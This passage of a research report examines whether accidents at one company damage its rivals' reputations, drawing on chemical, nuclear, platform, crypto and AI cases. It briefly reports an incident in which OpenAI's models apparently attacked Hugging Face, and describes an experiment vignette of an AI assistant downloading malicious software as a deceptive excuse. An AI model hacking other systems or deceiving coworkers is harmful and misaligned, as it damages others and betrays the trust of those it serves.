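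Barnett and King also compared members of the trade association with non-members. Before Responsible Care, members' accidents did more harm to other companies than non-members' accidents did. That extra harm disappeared once the scheme began. When another company had an accident, however, members' shares fared no better than non-members', so joining gave a company no special protection. Non-members shared the scheme's benefit without contributing, which is free riding, but the scheme survived.

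The timing is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on few early accidents. About 4 percent of Barnett and King's observations come from before Bhopal and 17 percent from the five years after it. If the observations were spread evenly across the 92 accidents, about four accidents would fall in the first period and sixteen in the second. Rivals' shares tend to move together after an accident, so observing hundreds of rivals does not make up for having few accidents. Memories of Bhopal may also have faded during the 1990s. Barnett and King tested for this and found no significant effect of the time since the disaster, but with so few early accidents they could not rule it out.

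### A shield without safety

The plant-level studies found no sign that Responsible Care made members cut pollution faster, and only uncertain evidence that it prevented accidents. Yet accidents at members' plants stopped hurting other companies. Barnett and King suggest that the scheme may have protected the industry's reputation through better communication, whether or not its members became safer.

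Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. It also improved the industry's centre for advising emergency crews on chemical accidents. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant reported losing old fears about it but still expected the industry to have accidents sometimes.

If this is how the scheme worked, it weakened members' motive to prevent each other's accidents, just as the advertising campaign did in the five-firm example. Andrew King accepts at least part of this account, saying in the Tuck School of Business article that the scheme raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the danger.

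There are more favourable explanations. People may have overreacted to minor spills after Bhopal, in which case reassuring them made their judgments more accurate. Investors may also have believed, perhaps correctly, that members had become safer. Barnett and King did not measure how much each company communicated, so their results cannot show which explanation is right. Research on Fukushima gives some reason to think that investors respond to the substance of what companies disclose. Beelitz, Cho and colleagues studied nuclear utilities in several countries and found that environmental information appeared to soften the fall in a company's share price, but simply publishing a separate report on social responsibility did not.

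### Losses that arrive slowly

An event study counts a future loss only if investors foresee it within the chosen window. Much of the cost of Three Mile Island came later, and investors could only guess at it in the first days after the accident. Rust and Rothwell (1995) treat the accident as the start of a permanent increase in safety regulation, and add that state regulators became more likely to stop utilities from passing operating costs on to customers.

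A longer window catches more of these costs but also more unrelated news. Researchers can instead treat a new law as the event. *Environmental Information and Market Reactions to Environmental Legislation* did this for the 1986 amendments to Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up toxic waste, and found that chemical companies more exposed to cleanup costs had worse share price reactions. But researchers must then work out how much of the law was due to any one accident. That is hard even for Three Mile Island, since 40 percent of the US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it (Koomey 2013, *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline*).

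Share prices also leave out costs that fall on people other than shareholders. If a regulator lets a utility charge its customers for new safety equipment, the utility's shareholders may lose little even though the accident was expensive.

### Why AI accidents are hard to study this way

An event study cannot show what a rival's accident cost a private company, because the company has no daily share price. A conglomerate's share price reflects all its businesses, so a loss in one can be hard to detect. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet, which also owns a huge advertising business. If AI made up a fifth of a company's value and an accident elsewhere cut the value of its AI business by 5 percent, its shares would fall by only 1 percent. Diversification may also have obscured losses after the Three Mile Island accident. Davidson and Thornton (1985), in *The Effect of Three Mile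 Island on Stock Returns*, found no significant loss among companies in the insurance pool that covered nuclear plants.

A fall of 1 percent is very hard to detect after a single incident. In Barnett and King's data, five-day abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points. The average loss across five equally volatile listed rivals would have to exceed roughly 9 percent to be distinguishable from chance, even if their shares moved independently. Large technology companies' shares are usually less volatile, but they also tend to move together, so five such companies provide less evidence than five independent ones would.

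The timing of disclosure is another difficulty in studying AI incidents. An explosion at a chemical plant becomes public at once, on a date the company did not choose. An AI developer may discover an incident privately and disclose it weeks later, perhaps on the day it releases a new model or reports its earnings. A researcher would then struggle to tell which piece of news moved share prices.

If an AI model breaks into another company's computers, investors may expect stricter rules, but they may also conclude that such models are more capable than they had thought and will sell well. These effects on rivals' share prices could cancel out even if the accident damaged the industry's reputation. To separate them, a researcher would need many incidents, or news about regulation alone, such as the Japanese compensation proposal in April 2011.

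## Case study evidence from online platforms and crypto exchanges

Online platforms and crypto exchanges resemble AI developers more closely than power plants and chemical works do, because they sell digital services, change them quickly and compete for many of the same users. Each industry had a scandal that cast doubt on companies with no part in it. In March 2019 a terrorist attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the killings on Facebook. In November 2022 the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, owing customers billions of dollars it could not repay. Companies in both industries responded within months, mostly with measures that cost little and left each company free to decide how to use them.

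### How a shared database helps block copies

A *hash* is a string of numbers that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, but nobody can recreate the file from it. Companies can therefore share hashes to tell each other which videos to look for, without sharing the videos or any data about who posted them. An exact hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so cropping a video prevents a match. A perceptual hash changes only slightly, so it can also catch altered copies, though it may sometimes match a harmless file.

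The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a shared database of hashes. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), it works like this:

1. Company A finds a terrorist video on its platform, calculates the hash and adds it to the database with a label, such as "glorification of terrorist acts".
2. A user uploads the same video to company B, which calculates its hash and finds the match.
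3. Company B reviews the video and decides under its own rules whether to remove it.

Company A has already found the video, so sharing the hash takes it little effort, and the match saves company B work. Hash sharing is therefore barely a costly practice in the sense used here. Free riding also does little damage, because a company that uses the list without adding to it does not make it less useful to the others.

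Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the database in December 2016, more than two years before the Christchurch attack. They founded GIFCT in June 2017, according to *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* (Stabile, 2025). GIFCT's *Fighting Terror with Tech* traces the effort to a surge of terrorist propaganda in the mid-2010s. At first the database covered only images and videos produced by those on a United Nations sanctions list, according to GIFCT (2022), so a lone attacker's video of a massacre fell outside its scope.

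### What the Christchurch attack changed

The attacker killed 51 people and injured 50. Over the following days, Meta, then called Facebook, found more than 800 versions of the video in circulation. On May 15, 2019, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. GIFCT's *What is the Christchurch Call?* (2020) reports that the video was still online more than a year later.

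The companies widened the database to include footage that attackers make of their own violence. They also created the Content Incident Protocol, a plan for responding together when such footage appears. Under the protocol, GIFCT alerts its members and governments, and members add hashes of each new version they find. The protocol was in place by September 2019, when Microsoft (2019) listed it among GIFCT's achievements. The companies first activated it that October, after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. In *Christchurch Call*, New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade counts it as one of three linked crisis protocols created since the Christchurch attack, along with a European protocol and one under the Call itself.

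That September, the companies also promised to make GIFCT an independent organization, which CNN (2019) described as a way to work more with outsiders. GIFCT began operating independently in 2020, with its own director and staff, but Meta kept managing the database until 2022. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube still have permanent seats on the board, which provides GIFCT's operating budget. Other members gained up to two elected seats, which Discord and Twitch won for 2026.

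These arrangements have lasted. GIFCT had activated its crisis procedures 35 times by the end of 2025. Fourteen of those were in 2025, up from seven in 2024, according to GIFCT (2025). It activated the procedures again in October 2026, after a violent extremist attack in Kuching, Malaysia. The Christchurch Call is also still running. Its secretariat has moved from the New Zealand and French governments to a private foundation, whose community includes 56 governments and 19 online service providers, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed by Its Multistakeholder*.

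The crisis protocol's effectiveness is harder to judge. After a gunman livestreamed an attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, GIFCT members shared hashes for 870 visually distinct items. GIFCT notes that this figure reflects how hard people tried to spread altered versions, but not how many people saw them.

### What members do and pay

GIFCT has grown steadily, though the database has grown more slowly than the membership:

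| | October 2022 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 22 | 39 |
| Services connected to the database | 12 | 23, including some still connecting |
| Hashes | 2.1 million | 2.4 million |
| Distinct images, videos and texts | 370,000 | 408,000 |

There are more hashes than distinct items because one video can exist in many nearly identical versions.

To join GIFCT, a company must publicly ban terrorist content, handle users' reports and appeals, publish regular data on what it removes, and commit to respecting human rights. In 2025 three platforms produced their first transparency reports while working with GIFCT's advisers. But members do not have to use the database. TikTok, Snap and the AI developer Anthropic all joined in 2025, and none is among the 23 services on GIFCT's list. Anthropic's absence may be reasonable, because the listed services deal mainly with content that users post.

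GIFCT costs little to run. It spent $3.2 million in 2025, or about $83,000 per member, of which only $216,000 went on incident response and the database. Its members have more than five billion monthly users combined. INPO's 2010 budget was about 30 times GIFCT's 2025 spending. This comparison leaves out what platforms spend on their own moderators, but it gives an idea of how little GIFCT itself can inspect. GIFCT also relied on voluntary contributions for years, until it revised its rules in 2025 to make membership dues compulsory.

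### Secrecy and wrongful removal

Only GIFCT and members that have signed an agreement can access the database, so outsiders, including governments, cannot check it. This secrecy is useful because people could test altered copies against an open list until one got through. But even GIFCT cannot fully check the database, because the database holds hashes and not the content behind them.

In 2022, GIFCT asked several members to review samples of the hashes they had submitted. They reported no significant errors and said that very few hashes were mislabeled or did not belong in the database. Members can also comment on each other's entries, but by the end of 2025 only about 2 percent of hashes had any feedback. In 2022, members disputed 6 percent of the hashes they reviewed from other members. GIFCT warns against applying that rate to the whole database because the reviewed hashes were not a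 random sample.

One company mistakenly listed a music video that was not violent, graphic or explicit, and removed its two hashes after another member objected. Other errors may be impossible to correct. Companies eventually delete banned content, partly to comply with privacy law, but GIFCT's general policy is to keep the hash, so nobody may be able to check whether the original belonged on the list.

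A wrong entry can lead several companies to make the same mistake, although it does not automatically remove anything. Just Security argued in 2019 that GIFCT's first transparency report did too little to allay concerns about freedom of expression. It cited a warning from Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a UN human rights expert, about deputizing companies to police loosely defined "terrorist content". Deletion can also destroy evidence of crimes. A human rights assessment that GIFCT commissioned recommended work on legal exceptions to preserve such evidence, and discussions were still under way in 2022.

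GIFCT has responded to some of the criticism. It published the human rights assessment in full, and researchers at START, a terrorism research consortium, later helped it draw up recommendations to make the database more transparent and accurate. In its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT promised to carry these out during 2025. But more openness would not let outsiders make a company use the database well.

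### Companies outside the scheme, and gaps inside it

The best evidence of what platforms do comes from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which used its legal powers in March 2024 to demand answers from six companies. Telegram, which was not a member of GIFCT, said it looked for copies of terrorist content it had already removed but did not use outside lists of such content. Terrorist material that another company had identified could therefore go undetected on Telegram.

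GIFCT's founders also had gaps in how they detected terrorist content. Google said YouTube used hashes only to find exact copies, even though the technology to find altered ones was available. Meta's WhatsApp had launched Channels, a broadcasting feature, without hash matching. Neither WhatsApp nor Meta's Messenger tried to detect livestreamed terrorism, five years after a killer used another Meta service to broadcast the Christchurch attack.

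X, formerly Twitter, challenged eSafety's demand at a tribunal, and the regulator published its findings without X's answers. Some GIFCT members had already come to believe that X's seat on the board damaged the group's credibility because of Hamas content on the platform, according to BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk’s X membership threatens its credibility*, which cites The Sunday Times. Like the chemical companies, these members feared for a reputation they shared with a competitor. X left in 2025, and GIFCT said publicly that X wanted to focus on its own safety work.

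GIFCT has little power over uncooperative members. As newpublic points out in *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*, GIFCT's members fund it, employees of its founding companies govern it, and it has no mechanism to enforce removal. Companies may also use their membership as an excuse to do less themselves.

Expulsion is also a poor penalty for this kind of scheme. Unlike a bank expelled from the New York Clearing House, a platform that loses access to the hashes can harm the remaining members. It becomes an easier place to post terrorist videos, which users can then link to from other platforms. GIFCT faced this problem in 2022, when it required companies using the database to join or at least start applying for membership, and five non-members lost access.

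Adverse selection is also different here, because a scheme that shares a safety tool needs the worst companies to join. Business for Social Responsibility, the non-profit that carried out GIFCT's human rights assessment, called this a dilemma because the companies with the highest risk may also benefit most from membership. Strict entry conditions can keep those companies from using the database.

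Regulators have begun to fill some of the gaps. In June 2026 the British regulator Ofcom decided to add crisis plans to its codes of practice for online services. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) applies to large services with a medium risk of harms such as terrorism and hate, and to services of any size with a high risk. These services should write a plan and review how well it worked after each crisis, and the large ones should also open a direct channel to the police. In November Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) added a recommendation that certain services use hash matching to detect terrorist content, though Parliament still had to consider it. The UK government notes that companies may use measures other than those in the codes if they can show that they are equally effective.

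### FTX and proof of reserves

A crypto exchange holds its customers' coins and money while they trade, so customers have to trust that it will pay them back. FTX, one of the largest exchanges, had secretly lent customers' money to Alameda Research, a trading firm with the same main owner, Sam Bankman-Fried. When doubts about Alameda's finances became public, customers rushed to withdraw. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, about $8 billion short of what it owed them.

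Rivals stood to gain from FTX's failure. Binance, the largest exchange, helped start the run on FTX by announcing that it would sell its holdings of a token issued by FTX. But the collapse also made customers ask whether their own exchanges had lent out their coins. Binance and others responded with *proof of reserves*, evidence that an exchange holds the coins it owes customers.

Proof of reserves, like the hash database, existed before the scandal that made it popular. Programmers had proposed it by 2014, when another large exchange, Mt. Gox, collapsed, and the exchange Kraken was using it before FTX failed. Kraken reported holding $19 billion in bitcoin and ether, and in December 2022 Crypto.com said it held enough to cover its customers' assets one-to-one, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Sector's Reserve Reports Can't Be Trusted, Says U.S. Audit Watchdog* (2023). By March 2023 such reports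 were popular across the industry, according to Blockworks' *Crypto 'Proof of Reserves' Don't Prove Solvency*.

#### A Merkle tree with four customers

A full proof has to show what the exchange owes as well as what it holds. An exchange can show what it owes without publishing everyone's balance by using a *Merkle tree*, which combines many hashes into one. Suppose its four customers are Ana with 5 coins, Ben with 3, Chen with 10 and Dora with 2.

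1. The exchange calculates an exact hash for each customer from an account code and the balance.
2. It combines Ana's and Ben's hashes, along with their total of 8 coins, into a new hash. It does the same for Chen and Dora, whose total is 12.
3. It combines those two hashes and totals into a final hash, called the root, and publishes it with the overall total of 20 coins.

To recalculate the root, Chen needs only Dora's hash and balance and the combined hash and total for Ana and Ben. If the result matches the published root, the exchange has counted Chen's 10 coins. If the exchange had recorded 9 coins instead, the roots would not match. Chen learns that some other customer has 2 coins, but not who. Even on an exchange with a million accounts, a customer needs only about 20 such hashes and totals.

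This method is weak because each customer can check only their own account. If the exchange leaves Dora out, the total falls to 18 coins, and only Dora can discover the omission. If it leaves out 100 customers and each has a 1 percent chance of checking, the chance that at least one will notice is 63 percent. A dishonest exchange would be safer leaving out one large account whose owner never logs in.

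#### Why assets mean little without debts

Showing that an exchange has coins is easier. Anyone can see how many coins a digital address holds, and the exchange can prove that it controls the address by signing a message with its secret key. But that says nothing about who else has a claim on the coins. Here are three exchanges that can each show 20 coins:

| Exchange | Coins shown | Owed to customers | Owed to lenders | Shortfall |
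|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20 | 20 | 0 | None |
| Owes customers more than it holds | 20 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Borrowed 10 coins for the inspection | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

A proof of assets looks the same in all three cases. A complete Merkle tree would expose the second exchange but not the third, because the lender is not a customer and so does not appear in the tree. The third exchange could return the borrowed coins the next day and have only 10 left for its customers.

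Staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, raised the same problem in March 2023. Their *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023) warned that these reports were not audits and gave the public no meaningful assurance. The reports probably excluded a company's debts, could not show whether it had borrowed the assets, and did not cover what it did with them afterwards. In some cases the company's managers chose which checks the accountants performed. Managers could also decide whether to publish the results. DLA Piper's *PCAOB staff warns investors (and auditors) about proof of crypto reserve reports* (2023) advised accounting firms and crypto companies to heed the warning too.

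The accounting firm Mazars paused its work for all crypto clients in December 2022, weeks after Binance had hired it, according to The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Warns Investors About Proof-of-Reserve Reports from Crypto Companies*. Mazars said it was concerned about how the public understood proof-of-reserve reports. Its own reputation could have suffered if a client had failed after publishing a report with Mazars's name on it.

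A full audit examines debts as well as assets, but US law does not generally require privately held companies to have one. Passing an audit also does not guarantee that a company is sound, since FTX had passed audits of its 2021 accounts.

#### What the law added

Binance, Kraken and OKX kept publishing proofs of reserves after the panic, and now let customers check that their balances are included in the total the exchange says it owes customers. This is better than a list of assets, but it doesn't rule out debts to others.

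The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, which began to apply to exchanges at the end of 2024, requires them to keep customers' coins separate from their own and forbids them to use customers' coins for their own account. It does not require proof of reserves. A 2023 Texas law requires larger exchanges to report every year what they owe customers and what they hold for them, with an auditor's attestation.

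FTX's collapse provides some evidence that requiring exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own protects customers. Japan already had this rule, and customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary could withdraw their money from February 2023. Customers of the main exchange had to wait until 2025 for the first bankruptcy payments. The two businesses had the same owner, so a difference in character is unlikely to explain the different outcomes.

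### Do cheap practices spread faster?

The histories of platforms and exchanges broadly support the idea that practices that cost a company little spread quickly after a scandal, while those that constrain it spread slowly or need a law. Platforms agreed on a crisis protocol within six months of Christchurch, and exchanges began publishing their reserves within weeks of FTX's collapse. But five years after Christchurch, some of GIFCT's founders still did not look for altered copies or livestreamed attacks on all their services, and some exchanges stopped using customers' coins only when laws forced them to.

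Companies may have acted quickly for reasons other than low cost. Hash sharing and proof of reserves both existed before the scandals, so companies could expand or copy a practice that already worked. Developing a new practice might have taken years, even if it was cheap. In the platforms' case, governments were also involved from the start, and the Christchurch Call pushed the companies to reform GIFCT. The platforms' quick response is therefore weak evidence that companies would have acted just to protect a shared reputation.

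Some platforms did not take part even though the cost was low. Telegram used no outside hashes, and Ofcom was still writing hash matching and crisis plans into its codes in 2026. GIFCT recruited the most new members in 2025, six years after the Christchurch attack. After a scandal, the companies at the centre of public attention may act quickly, but the rest have less reason to follow.

The exchanges' response was also not peer enforcement. Exchanges that published proof of their reserves did so to keep their own customers, and no joint body punished those that refused. Customers could move their money to an exchange they trusted more, so each exchange had a motive to stand out as safe. But an insolvent exchange could look just as safe by borrowing coins for a day.

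## Experiments and polls on whether people blame AI or one company

When people hear that an AI system has failed, they can blame the company that built it or AI in general. Other developers suffer only if the blame spreads beyond that company. In experiments, participants readily think less of other AI systems after one fails. But most of these experiments don't name the companies, and after real accidents customers seem to turn mainly against the company at fault.

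### From one algorithm to another

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on whether people generalize more from an algorithm's mistake than from a person's. In the first, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 to 32 hours a week. Some read that an algorithm had cut her hours, and the rest read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

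To compare results across studies, researchers divide such a gap by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. The result is called Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (5.32 − 4.84) ÷ 1.32 = 0.36

The effect is modest. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60 percent of the time. The effect was almost the same in a nationally representative US sample (0.35) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (0.34).

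Participants also thought algorithms resembled each other more than people do, and this belief accounted for most of the gap. In a study of 403 people, some participants read that the states' algorithms had little in common because different contractors had trained them. Their average rating for the second algorithm was 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. The average was 5.28 among participants who had not read this. In another study, the gap disappeared when a human made the final decision with the algorithm's help.

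These studies compare an AI failure with a human failure, but not with a case where nothing failed. They therefore cannot show how much the first algorithm's mistake lowered trust in the second, since participants may have expected algorithms to make mistakes anyway.

In one of the later studies, Longoni and colleagues told 299 people about the same error by an algorithm, a person or a brand, and asked how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The average ratings were 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. Participants mostly attributed the brand's error to human decisions. An accident at an AI developer involves both a brand and an algorithm, so the damage to rivals may depend on whether people attribute it to the company or to AI.

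### Judging all AIs by one

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included a comparison without a misdeed. Participants read about an office assistant, either human or AI. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted its coworkers' work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. The first experiment had 720 participants and described the AI as a chatbot. The second had 684, named the assistant Ezal, and asked about AIs or humans in general.

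Participants rated how likely the wider group was to behave immorally, from 1 to 7:

| Group | After the ordinary act | After the harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

The rise for AIs in general is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.8. It was about 40 percent as large as the rise for Ezal, the culprit, whose rating went from 2.38 to 5.17 when participants believed it was an AI.

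The "double standard" in the title is that participants held one AI's misdeed against all AIs but did not hold one human's against all humans. People know how varied humans are, so one bad assistant tells them little about humans in general. Participants did hold the human's misdeed against human assistants as a group, and the first experiment found no significant difference between human assistants and chatbots. Even after the misdeed, participants thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally.

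Both experiments measured opinions immediately after an invented story, so they did not test whether the effect would last a month or whether anyone would stop using a product. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, came a little closer to measuring behaviour by giving people several tasks with help from different algorithms. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), one algorithm's poor performance made participants less willing to use unrelated ones.

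### Category stigma

*Category stigma* is a bad reputation attached to a whole type of product. It differs slightly from a shared reputation, which belongs to a group of firms. A company with an excellent record can acquire the stigma just by starting to sell the product, and may be able to lose it by stopping.

After romaine lettuce caused an outbreak of food poisoning in 2018, shoppers also avoided other leafy greens until investigators traced the source to particular regions. In *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover*, Chang and Rim (2026) use this case to introduce their argument that the spread of blame depends on whether people see the cause as specific to one company or common to the industry.

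In an experiment to test this, 209 people read a news article about an invented solar panel maker, BrightMingle, which had claimed 32 percent efficiency for panels that achieved only 13 percent. One group first read that BrightMingle had done this before, and another that the practice was widespread in the industry. A third read only about the latest scandal. Compared with the third group, people who knew of BrightMingle's bad record blamed the industry 0.67 points less on a seven-point scale, and those who had read that the practice was widespread blamed it 0.60 points more. People who blamed the industry more also trusted it less, but the resulting changes in trust were small, about 0.2 points in either direction. A second experiment, about a failure of competence instead of honesty, had consistent results.

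If AI works the same way, a first serious accident at a respected developer could hurt its rivals more than another accident at a notorious one. Similar accidents at several developers would be worse for all of them, because people would find it harder to blame just one.

A scandal at one company is also more likely to hurt companies that resemble it. Roehm and Tybout (2006) ran three experiments on this in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* As Longoni and colleagues summarize the research, a scandal spreads more easily when the company is typical of its category, so a scandal over Burger King's meat could hurt Wendy's. A shared name or country of origin also strengthens the effect, according to research on car recalls described by Ames (2017) in *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press*. Victoria University of Wellington's *Report offers advice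 for avoiding 'crisis contagion'* adds that a shared brand strategy can do so too, as when several companies present themselves as fair-trade suppliers. By the same logic, an AI developer that advertises its safety could suffer when another developer that advertises its safety has an accident.

But Chang and Rim cite a 2021 study which found that harm to other companies grew with market overlap only up to a point, after which competitors began to gain.

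The role of unfamiliarity is less certain. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people have too little experience of AI to distinguish one kind from another. Longoni and colleagues found that people who were uncomfortable with new technology generalized more, but scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge made no difference. Knowing particular products may help people tell AI systems apart more than knowing how algorithms work. A strong brand can also distinguish a company from its competitors, at least before an accident. In research described by The Conversation, Tesla's brand reduced the perceived risk of driverless cars four times as much as Ford's did.

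### What driverless car crashes did to opinion

Public reaction to driverless cars can be studied after real accidents involving real companies. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The same month, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system was in a fatal crash in California. F&I Magazine's *AAA* (2018) reported on a poll published that May by AAA, the American motoring organization. In it, 73 percent of drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63 percent in late 2017. Among millennials, the figure rose from 49 to 64 percent, according to Fortune (2018).

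The 10-point rise suggests that the crashes hurt trust in self-driving cars in general. But Tesla was still the most trusted company for self-driving cars in a survey of 1,326 people in March and April, after both crashes, according to CleanTechnica's *The Most Trusted Company For Self-Driving Tech?* (2018). This ranking can't show whether trust in all the companies had fallen, because people can lose trust in a technology without changing their minds about which company is best at it.

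An earlier accident had a smaller effect. After news of a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, awareness of self-driving technology rose by about 10 points in one survey, while interest fell by only about three (Fortune, 2016). One possible reason is that people could blame the driver. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) found that when a human and a car sharing control both made mistakes, participants put less of the blame on the car. But in five of six scenarios in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, participants blamed a driverless car more than a human driver for an identical crash.

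Blame can also fall heavily on one company. Tesla's YouGov "Buzz" score, which compares the good and bad things people have heard about a brand, fell from 9.8 to −2.6 in the eight days after news of another Autopilot crash.

#### Cruise and Waymo

In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that Cruise's failure to be open with regulators probably hurt the company more than the crash did. But the accident and other bad publicity left the whole industry lacking the trust of regulators, legislators and the public. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) also reports that the whole industry was affected, largely because of how Cruise dealt with regulators.

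The following year, AAA found that 91 percent of drivers did not trust self-driving vehicles. Quartz linked this distrust partly to Cruise. People who are unsure about the vehicles may neither fear nor trust them, so this figure is not comparable with the 73 percent who were afraid in 2018. In 2025, 60 percent of motorists reported fear and slightly more than 9 percent reported trust, according to *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which leaves roughly three in ten who expressed neither.

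Meanwhile Waymo, Cruise's main rival, was selling hundreds of thousands of robotaxi rides a week. A company can grow quickly despite widespread fear of its product if enough people are willing to use it. Polls about driverless cars in general cannot show whether the Cruise accident slowed Waymo's growth or helped it by removing a competitor.

### Polls on AI

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In December 2022, 38 percent were more concerned than excited. The figure was 52 percent in August 2023 and 50 percent in June 2025. Most of the increase came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, without an accident comparable to Three Mile Island. People can therefore become more worried about AI just from hearing more about it.

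Some distrust of AI has little to do with how AI companies behave. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research in several countries, reports that people with little confidence in national institutions also tend to distrust AI. It also finds that people trust AI less when they cannot understand or check its output.

These trends make it hard to measure the effect of the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Voter sentiment had already turned sharply against AI, according to Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, a commentary on how AI companies might regulate themselves, so a lower rating after July could simply continue that trend. To detect a spillover, a pollster would have to ask about trust in several named developers, in the same words, shortly before and after the incident. If trust in OpenAI fell by 10 points and trust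 in Anthropic and Google by 4, the difference would suggest how much people distinguished between the companies.

Press coverage gives some idea of how blame could spread from OpenAI to the rest of the industry. An expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) said, "What happens inside frontier AI companies now clearly affects everyone outside of them." Readers who accept this are more likely to blame the industry than OpenAI alone. Chang and Rim found that trust in other companies suffered when people blamed the industry.

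### Character.AI and Grok

Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with fictional companions, faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, according to Futurism, but its platform sold at auction that December for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. The lawsuits may not have been the only cause of its failure.

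Character.AI's rivals came under more political scrutiny. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. The order could be a spillover from Character.AI's record, or the regulator may have been responding to similar problems at several companies. OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used ChatGPT.

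The controversies over Grok, xAI's chatbot, mostly affected xAI rather than other AI companies. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X. Within a week, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor its rivals seem to have lost much standing with the department. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, but not chatbots in general, after users had made it produce sexualized images of real people. Elon Musk had promoted Grok as less restricted than its competitors, which made it easier to blame its failures on xAI's own choices.

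Neither case cleanly measures lost sales, because AI use was growing so fast that a rival could lose customers over a scandal and still end the year with many more than it started with.

### What a loss of trust costs

A one-point fall on a seven-point scale doesn't show how much money a company would lose, which it needs to know when deciding whether to pay for its rivals' safety. Longoni and colleagues asked about intentions as well as opinions. In a study of 201 people, nearly all of them parents, participants read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person. Those who read about the algorithm were less inclined to apply for family benefits calculated by another algorithm than those who read about the person were to apply for benefits calculated by another person (*d* = 0.55). But someone who stops trusting ChatGPT can switch to Claude, an option that a family that distrusts its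 state's benefits system doesn't have.

Suppose that five AI developers each sell $20 billion worth of services a year. After an accident at one, customers who account for 3 percent of sales at each of the other four stop using AI, so each rival loses $0.6 billion. But if the developer at fault also loses 12 percent of its sales to the four rivals in equal shares, each rival wins back the $0.6 billion. If more customers switched, the rivals would gain sales overall, even though surveys would correctly show that the accident had reduced trust in AI.

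Sales data can measure such losses better than surveys can. In the research on car recalls that Ames describes, Abhishek Borah and Gerard Tellis estimated that a 1 percent rise in concern about a rival brand cost a car maker about $3.8 million a month in lost sales. If the loss grew in proportion, a 10 percent rise that lasted a year would cost about $456 million, enough to justify some spending on a rival's safety. AI developers may lose less than car makers, because many customers can switch AI models more easily than cars. Or they may lose more, because people know less about how AI models differ than about how cars do.

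Distrust of AI may also hurt developers politically. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still vote against a data center, so developers can lose public support before they lose customers.

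## How AI developers compete on safety and check each other

AI developers have copied some of each other's safety practices, tested each other's models and warned each other about attacks. But they have no equivalent of INPO, so no joint body can inspect a developer's unreleased models. The main penalty for carelessness is criticism, which a company can ignore.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can make the whole industry safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls this a "race to the top". A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, gains recruits, customers or good publicity from it, and so gives its rivals a reason to copy it. With recruits, it works like this:

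1. Anthropic becomes known for some practice, which Amodei calls X.
2. A candidate turns down other developers and joins Anthropic because of X.
3. Amodei asks the candidate to tell the other companies so.
4. Once a few candidates have done this, the other companies become much more interested in X.

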